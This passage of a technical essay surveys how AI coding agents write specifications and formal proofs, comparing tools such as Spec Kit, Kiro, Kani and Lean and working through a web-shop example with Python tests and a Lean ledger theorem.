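| lean-zip, 2026 | a few lines for a main theorem | – | – | ten agents | Decompression reverses compression | Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime |
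| Zellic and V12, 2026 | – | one program with glibc | – | about six weeks, agents and experts | Runs that reach `main` end as specified | Lean, models of x86 and Linux |
| Claude Agent SDK, 2026 | written by Claude | an existing toolkit | – | a couple of short prompts | Properties of Claude's model | Claude's translation of the code |
| 3DGen | one description per format | generated C | generated with the code | agents, plus experts who built the toolchain | The parser accepts exactly the described messages | 3D toolchain, C compiler |

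The hand-made systems have rich specifications and took years. Most of the ag projects took far less time, but their proofs cover narrower properties or leave the link to the real code unproved. No project in the table has a specification as full as seL4's and took as little labour as the agent projects.

### Will cheap proofs make verification mainstream?

Kleppmann made that prediction in December 2025. He argued that for most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. Models change this by writing proofs cheaply. They also increase demand for proofs, since Kleppmann would rather have a proof than have people review AI-written code. A model's mistakes in a proof do little harm, because the proof checker rejects them.

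The evidence supports the claim that proofs now take much less effort to produce. The seL4 team wrote about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year. At that pace, 180 million lines would take 18,000 person-years. This comparison overstates the effort, because machine-written proofs about machine code are surely more repetitive and the absence of crashes is easier to prove. But even a hundredth of that effort, 180 person-years, would be nine times what seL4 took.

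Their cost in money is harder to estimate. OpenNET's account of the Anthropic project includes no token count or price, so it can't be compared with the figure of half a working day per line. The best price figures come from benchmarks, where agents were given specifications and proved typical tasks in existing Verus projects for around $15 each.

Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* offers a smaller comparison. In July 2025, the company's staff spent four person-weeks on a Rocq proof that every transaction its blockchain accepts can pay its fee. They now estimate that agents could do more than 95% of that work, but nobody reran it to check.

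Most of these projects still needed experts. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps alone but needed a human "project manager". The x86 project also relied on expert guidance, but lean-zip's agents did not.

The evidence that verification has become mainstream shows attention more than use. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, points to a spike in Google searches and an effort to verify the messaging app Signal from end to end. Keles thinks the prediction has already come true, citing the number of new companies and the interest from people who lead popular coding tools. But verification specialists, AI companies and the Lean community carried out nearly all the work in the table. Cherny is the clearest example of a product developer using formal methods on ordinary software, and he used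 them to find bugs.

Kleppmann's stronger claim, that developers could skip reviewing AI-written code that comes with a proof, has little support so far. None of the crash proofs would justify skipping review, since a library that never crashes can still return wrong answers. lean-zip comes closest to supporting the claim, but it crashed on a 156-byte file. Kleppmann's description of proof checkers as small and verified is also too generous, given the bug Carneiro found in Lean's kernel.

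Culture now looks like a smaller problem than missing specifications and unverified code beneath the proofs, which caused the faults in these projects. Kleppmann expected culture to be the main obstacle because people take time to realise that formal methods have become practical, but interest has grown quickly.

As proofs become easier to produce, the word "verified" may become less informative. Keles notes that when a proof took years, readers could assume it covered a property worth proving, because the reputations of the people who wrote it depended on that choice. An agent can now prove a trivial property overnight, so Keles wants people to name the property they proved instead of calling software "formally verified". For example, 123 libraries would be described as having entry points that do not crash on a modelled RISC-V machine, which is still a remarkable result.

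### Is the specification longer and harder than the program?

The specifications of the systems in the table are shorter than their code. seL4's specification is 56% as long as its C code, CompCert's language definitions come to about 70% of the compiler, and each of IronFleet's specifications takes up a tiny fraction of the code. Livshits, however, argues in the essay for Imperial College London that a full specification of a messy real application is often longer and harder to write than the application.

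Livshits points out that line counts can mislead. A programmer works out what the program should do while writing it, but someone who writes a separate specification has to do that thinking in advance, so each line of the specification may take more work. The seL4 project is a rare case where this can be checked, because the team recorded its time. The abstract specification took about four person-months, while designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years. The specification was therefore less work as well as shorter, though the people who wrote it were experts and the design work helped them too.

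Kleppmann's claim that writing a specification is far easier than writing a proof can be true alongside Livshits's, because Kleppmann compares the specification with the proof and Livshits compares it with the program. For seL4, the specification took four person-months and the proof took 20 person-years. But if agents write both the code and the proof, the specification may become most of the remaining human work, even if it takes no longer to write than before.

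Still, these systems are a poor test of Livshits's claim, because people chose them partly for their short specifications. A compiler should preserve a program's meaning, a replicated service should act like one machine, and decompression should undo compression. An online shop's specification would be much longer, because it would have to cover discounts, refunds, tax rules and what happens when a payment provider fails halfway through. Much of that exists only in the code and in the heads of the people who run the shop.

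Developers can avoid the problem by writing partial specifications, which are short because they leave most behaviour open. Anthropic's researchers needed only the existing fuzz entry points, and a shop could prove that stock never goes negative without formalising its refund policy. The Claude Agent SDK is the most ordinary application among these projects, but the published result is a set of bug fixes rather than a full specification, so it can't settle whether Livshits is right.

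## Where current tools stand, from prompt files to proof assistants

Many coding tools now produce a file called a specification. With some tools, a test runner or proof checker uses part of that file. With others, only a language model reads it, and the model might not follow it.

### Instruction files and Spec Kit

Instruction files such as AGENTS.md are the simplest of these tools. According to Agentic Software Engineering's *Skills*, an agent always reads them, but it loads a skill, a package of instructions and scripts for one kind of job, only when a job needs it. A line such as "keep lists in their original order" makes the agent more likely to do so, but a program that breaks the rule raises no error. These files had little measurable effect on correctness in the experiments described earlier.

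Spec Kit, GitHub's open-source toolkit, divides the work into phases, each producing a Markdown document that is used in the next. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) describes the process. The developer gives the `/specify` command a high-level prompt, and the agent writes the full specification. Further commands produce a technical plan and a list of tasks. The developer may therefore have written only a sentence or two of a long specification, and the rest is the agent's guesses until someone checks it.

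GitHub's *Spec Kit* documentation claims that with this method "specifications become executable". Programmers usually call a specification executable if a machine can run it against the code. Spec Kit's documents are executable only in the looser sense that an agent can build something from them. Microsoft's *Examine the GitHub Spec Kit* more accurately says that the files "actively drive AI code generation", which doesn't imply any check on the result.

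Spec Kit includes quality checklists and a comparison of its documents with one another. But Böckeler (2025) points out in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* that an AI model interprets the checklists, so nothing guarantees that it respects them. In Böckeler's trial, the agent wrote planning notes about existing classes, then mistook the notes for a request and generated the same classes again. Newer models may make that mistake less often, but the documents still contain nothing that would catch it.

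### Tools that connect requirements to tests

*Spec Format*, from Tessl, a company that builds tools for coding agents, defines a Markdown file that holds functional requirements and the unit tests that verify them. `[@test]` links show a reviewer which tests cover the specification. After a change, someone has to rerun those tests and keep the links accurate, which Tessl describes as a manual workflow. A link also doesn't show that a test is adequate. For example, a requirement to drop every repeated number could link to a test whose only input is [1,2,3], which has no repeats.

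Böckeler also tried a more ambitious Tessl product, then in private beta, in which people edit only the specification and the tool generates the code. The same specification produced different code on different runs, and Böckeler had to make it more and more specific to get more repeatable results.

Kiro, Amazon's coding environment, goes further in deriving checks from prose. Kiro's *Feature Specs* explains that requirements follow a pattern called EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, and claims that this makes them unambiguous. The duplicates task fits the pattern perfectly well and keeps both of its readings:

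```text
WHEN a user submits a list of numbers
THE SYSTEM SHALL return the list without duplicates
```

Kiro's developers evidently know this, because they built an optional step to find such ambiguities. As Kiro's *Requirements analysis* describes it, a language model translates each requirement several times into SMT-LIB, the input language of SMT solvers, and a solver groups the translations that are logically equivalent. The tool then measures how far the model disagrees with itself. If p is the share of translations in each group, the standard measure is the entropy

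H = −Σ p log₂ p

If six translations out of ten keep one copy of each number and four drop repeated numbers entirely, the entropy H is about 0.97. If all ten agree, H is 0. Kiro accepts the most common translation when H is low, rejects all the translations when H is high, and asks the user a question with two possible answers when H is in between.

This method makes clever use of a model's inconsistency, but it misses ambiguities that the model resolves the same way every time. Lahiri noted that a typical model reads "remove duplicates" as keeping one copy. If all ten translations do so, Kiro finds no disagreement and never asks a developer who wanted [1,3,4] to clarify.

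The analysis also compares the requirements only with one another, not with the code. To check the code, Kiro has a separate feature that turns requirements into property-based tests. Even if the requirement clearly asked for [1,3,4], the property might be the rule from the first Hypothesis test, and a program that always returns an empty list passes that test. Kiro's *Correctness with Property-based tests* lists weak properties among the method's limitations and states that the tests are not formal verification.

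Kiro was less careful in its launch announcement, where it presented the feature as measuring whether code "actually matches what you specified". The tests measure only whether any of some hundreds or thousands of random inputs broke a property that a model inferred from a sentence. They can still be valuable. In Kiro's *Property-Based Testing Caught a Security Bug I Never Would Have Found*, a test of a chat application's storage code exposed a security bug on its 75th iteration, so a run of 50 would have missed it.

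Kiro's generated tests are optional by default. According to its feature list, only the desktop editor offers them, though teams working from the terminal can still analyse their requirements.

### Type checkers, linters and bounded checks

Any agent that can run commands can also run a type checker or a linter (a program that uses fixed rules to flag suspicious code). In January 2026, Kiro's team described giving its agent the editor's diagnostics. Developers have to do almost nothing to specify these checks, since the types and rules are usually in the project already. Runtime contracts are ordinary code, so they don't require a special product either, but somebody has to ask the agent to write them.

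Kani, a checker for Rust, offers something between testing and proof. The user or agent writes a harness, a small function that calls the real code with unspecified inputs and asserts something about the result. skills.sh's *kani-proof*, a skill that teaches agents to use Kani, describes the resulting proofs as exhaustive, but they are exhaustive only within the bounds set for the check. For a Rust version of `remove_duplicates`, Kani might cover every list of up to four integers, far more lists than random testing could try, but it would miss a buffer overflow that first occurs with five.

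### Verifiers and proof assistants in an agent's hands

Dafny, Verus, Lean and Rocq all run from the command line, so an agent can use them in the same edit-and-retry loop as in the benchmarks. Claude used Rocq and Verus in the Anthropic and Theorem project. Packaged skills mainly save the work of setting up the tools. *FM Meets AI*, by Beyer, Lemberger and Wachowitz, presents skills that let an agent such as Claude Code list the available tools, select properties, run the checks and interpret the results. ClawHub's *Formal Methods* skill is narrower and calls Lean, Rocq and the SMT solver Z3 on files the agent supplies.

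The most complete package of this kind is Michael Denyer's *agent-formal-verify*, which is listed in the Pi coding agent's directory. It follows the method that Boris Cherny used on the Claude Agent SDK. The agent models thread interleavings in TLA+ and arithmetic in Lean, and uses Kani to check production Rust functions directly. It also tests each property against deliberate mistakes, which should expose vacuous properties. Reports must state the assumptions, the bounds and any unfinished proofs, and they include commands for rerunning the checks so the user needn't rely on the agent's account.

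With TLA+ and Lean, the agent's model can still differ from the code. *Formal*, a checker built on Lean, looks for differences by running both on a list of inputs. In an example from its documentation, a function wraps an index around a ring of a given size, and the tool reports that the Lean function "matches" the Python one after comparing five inputs. Five inputs can't establish that, and the result can depend on which inputs are chosen. For an index of 7 and a size of −3, Python's remainder operator gives −2 and Lean's gives 1, so a list without negative sizes would miss the difference.

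Other tools derive the Lean version by fixed rules. Lynx, introduced on December 1 in *Formally verifying Erlang/Elixir programs with embedded Lean proofs* (Valim, 2026), lets developers write laws in Erlang or Elixir, translates them to Lean and checks proofs about the actual code. Valim used it to prove that encoding and then decoding data with Erlang's JSON library recovers the original. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes a similar approach for production cryptography in Rust, where extraction tools produce the Lean code and AI provers supply the proofs. Both use the kind of mechanical translation that Tolmach and Klaus recommend, so the translator becomes part of the trusted base.

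One of those provers was Harmonic's Aristotle, which the company's *Aristotle Learns to Code* presents as a mathematical system extended to software. According to Agent Skills' *Aristotle Lean*, a user can send it Lean code with `sorry` in place of the missing proofs, and it fills them in or returns a counterexample if the statement is false. It also accepts plain English, but then it has to choose one meaning for an ambiguous phrase such as "removes duplicates" before it can prove anything.

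A finished Lean file still needs some inspection if an AI wrote it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) argues that such files are an important signal only after further tests, and that nobody had yet run those tests systematically on the Lean code in OpenAI's October release of mathematics papers.

The table lists what each tool takes and what it checks. An agent often writes the second column on the user's behalf.

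| Tool | What the user writes | What a machine checks | What stays unchecked | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md and similar files | Instructions | Nothing | Whether the code follows them | Prompt |
| Spec Kit | A prompt, then edits to the agent's documents | Nothing, apart from a model's review | Whether the code meets the documents | Structured document |
| Tessl | Requirements linked to tests | The tests, when somebody runs them | Whether a test covers its requirement | Document with example tests |
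| Kiro's requirements analysis | EARS sentences | Conflicts and gaps between sentences | The code, and the translation into logic | Structured document |
| Kiro's property tests | EARS sentences | The code on random inputs | Other inputs, and the translation into properties | Property-based tests |
| Type checkers and linters | Types and rules | The whole program, for those rules | Most of what the program is for | Types |
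| Kani | A harness with assertions | Every input within the bounds | Larger inputs | Contracts, proved within bounds |
| TLC | A TLA+ model and properties | Every reachable state of a finite model | The code, and larger instances | TLA+ |
| Dafny and Verus | Contracts | The code, for all allowed inputs | Whether the contract is the right one | Logical contracts |
| Lean and Rocq | A theorem | Every step of the proof | Whether the theorem is the right one, and any separate model | Dependent types |
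| Aristotle | A Lean statement or English | The proof, using Lean | The same, and the reading of any English | Dependent types |

### What is known about adoption

Evidence of use is strongest for instruction files, which appear in tens of thousands of public repositories. That count doesn't show how many teams keep the files up to date.

GitHub reports that Spec Kit has more than 96,000 stars, over 200 contributors and integrations with 30 coding agents. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest. They can't replace the reports Böckeler wanted from people who had used such tools for some time on a real codebase. Böckeler's own trial was discouraging. Kiro turned a small bug into four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria, and Spec Kit's documents were so repetitive that Böckeler would rather have reviewed the code. Kiro now has a separate workflow for bug fixes and a quicker mode for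 well-understood features.

Denyer's formal verification skill had about 2,500 downloads a month in late November 2026, and 329 in the latest week. That weekly rate equals about 1,400 a month, so downloads had either slowed or come in a burst, perhaps after Cherny's post. Automated systems also download packages, and a download doesn't show that anyone finished a proof. The skill probably has hundreds of regular users at most.

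Most of the other evidence is announcements. SMEStreet's *Kiro Rolls Out New IDE Features For Smarter Spec-Based Coding* reports the Kiro team's statement that the broader industry has recognised the value of spec-driven development. Lean's timeline lists prizes, press coverage and a hackathon at Google. Least Authority, which sells security audits, says in *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) that formal methods are gaining traction in such audits. The firm sees demand at first hand, but it also has a reason to encourage it.

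Tessl may have moved away from its original idea. Its old documentation page on spec-driven development now returns an error and suggests pages about its agent, skills and plugins, but users can still install its spec-driven package.

### Mixing the levels in a web shop

Few products need the same level of specification throughout. A web shop has a layout, prices, stock and payments, and mistakes in these differ in how much harm they do and how easy it is to state a rule against them.

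Prose and a sketch are enough for the layout. A developer can see at once whether the agent has put the basket in the wrong place, and no formal rule captures "easy to find". An instruction file can hold conventions such as which colours and components to use.

The rules for orders are also prose, but they can contradict each other. In the Kiro team's example, the shop must (1) fulfil an order if the items are in stock, (2) place it on backorder if they aren't, (3) never place anything on backorder, (4) refund cancelled orders, and (5) not fulfil an order that is cancelled and refunded. A careful reader would notice that rules 2 and 3 conflict. The solver also finds a less obvious conflict between rules 1 and 5. If a customer resubmits a cancelled order and the items are in stock, rule 1 requires the shop to fulfil the order and rule 5 forbids it.

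The method can also raise false alarms when the model lacks background facts about shops. For example, people don't usually write down that a customer can't cancel an order before submitting it, so the solver may report a conflict that could never happen.

Pricing suits property-based tests, since the rules are arithmetic and the combinations are endless. In this test, amounts are in cents, and `checkout` returns the sum paid and the refund due on each item:

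```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.integers(1, 100_000), min_size=1),
       st.integers(0, 100))
def test_discount_and_refunds(prices, percent):
    paid, refunds = checkout(prices, percent)
    exact = sum(prices) * (100 - percent)   # in hundredths of a cent
    assert abs(100 * paid - exact) <= 50    # right to the nearest cent
    assert sum(refunds) == paid
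```

Three items at $1.05 with 10% off come to $2.835, and the shop charges $2.84. If the program rounds each refund up separately, it pays back 95 cents three times, or $2.85, and the last line fails. The test is still weak, because it accepts a program that assigns the whole refund to the first item. Another rule could require each refund to be within a cent of that item's share.

Testing with random prices won't show what happens when two customers buy the last item at the same moment. Eisele (2026), in *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java*, had an agent build this case with one item, two callers and the same faulty check-then-subtract code as in the TLA+ example. A property-based test tried a thousand stock values on the subtraction rule alone, which was correct, so the test could not detect the race. Another test made both callers wait after the check until each had passed it,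 which reproduced the fault on every run. Eisele also had the agent write a TLA+ model and a Lean proof, and wants such checks in the build so that a later agent's code is tested against the rule even if that agent never sees the original conversation.

A model of a real shop would also have to cover reservations, which end in a sale or expire if the payment fails. The TLA+ invariant might be that available, reserved and sold items always add up to the number delivered. A liveness property could require that every reservation eventually ends. The team would still have to connect the model to the database code, for instance by checking recorded traces against the model.

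The payment ledger is small, changes rarely and is expensive to get wrong, so it is the best candidate for a proof. In double-entry bookkeeping, every payment takes money from one account and adds it to another, so the amounts in each entry sum to zero. In Lean:

```lean
structure Posting where
  account : Nat
  amount  : Int     -- cents, negative for money going out

def total (ps : List Posting) : Int :=
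  (ps.map (fun p => p.amount)).sum

def post (ledger entry : List Posting) : List Posting :=
  if total entry = 0 then ledger ++ entry else ledger

theorem post_keeps_balance (ledger entry : List Posting)
    (h : total ledger = 0) : total (post ledger entry) = 0 := by
  sorry
```

An agent or Aristotle could replace the `sorry` with a short proof. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) suggests that proofs could also make AI development faster. Here, an agent could rewrite `post` for speed, and the team could accept the new version once the theorem passed again.

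A theorem that `post` keeps the ledger balanced is too weak, because a `post` that ignores every entry also satisfies it. The specification needs a second clause requiring the ledger to record every balanced entry, and a third to cover repeated messages. Without the third, if the payment provider sends the same confirmation twice, `post` will record two balanced entries and charge the customer's account twice.

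The team could write the rest of the shop in Lean too. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a complete blogging site with a server, a database and web pages, built to pass the standard RealWorld test suites. Most of the code is ordinary engineering, and only a few properties have proofs.

Specifying code at several levels leaves gaps between them. The pricing test covers the amount `checkout` returns, and the theorem covers entries that reach the ledger, but neither covers the code that passes the amount from `checkout` to the ledger. If that code treated cents as dollars, the customer would pay $284 instead of $2.84 and the ledger would still balance. A test that makes a purchase and then checks the ledger would catch the error.
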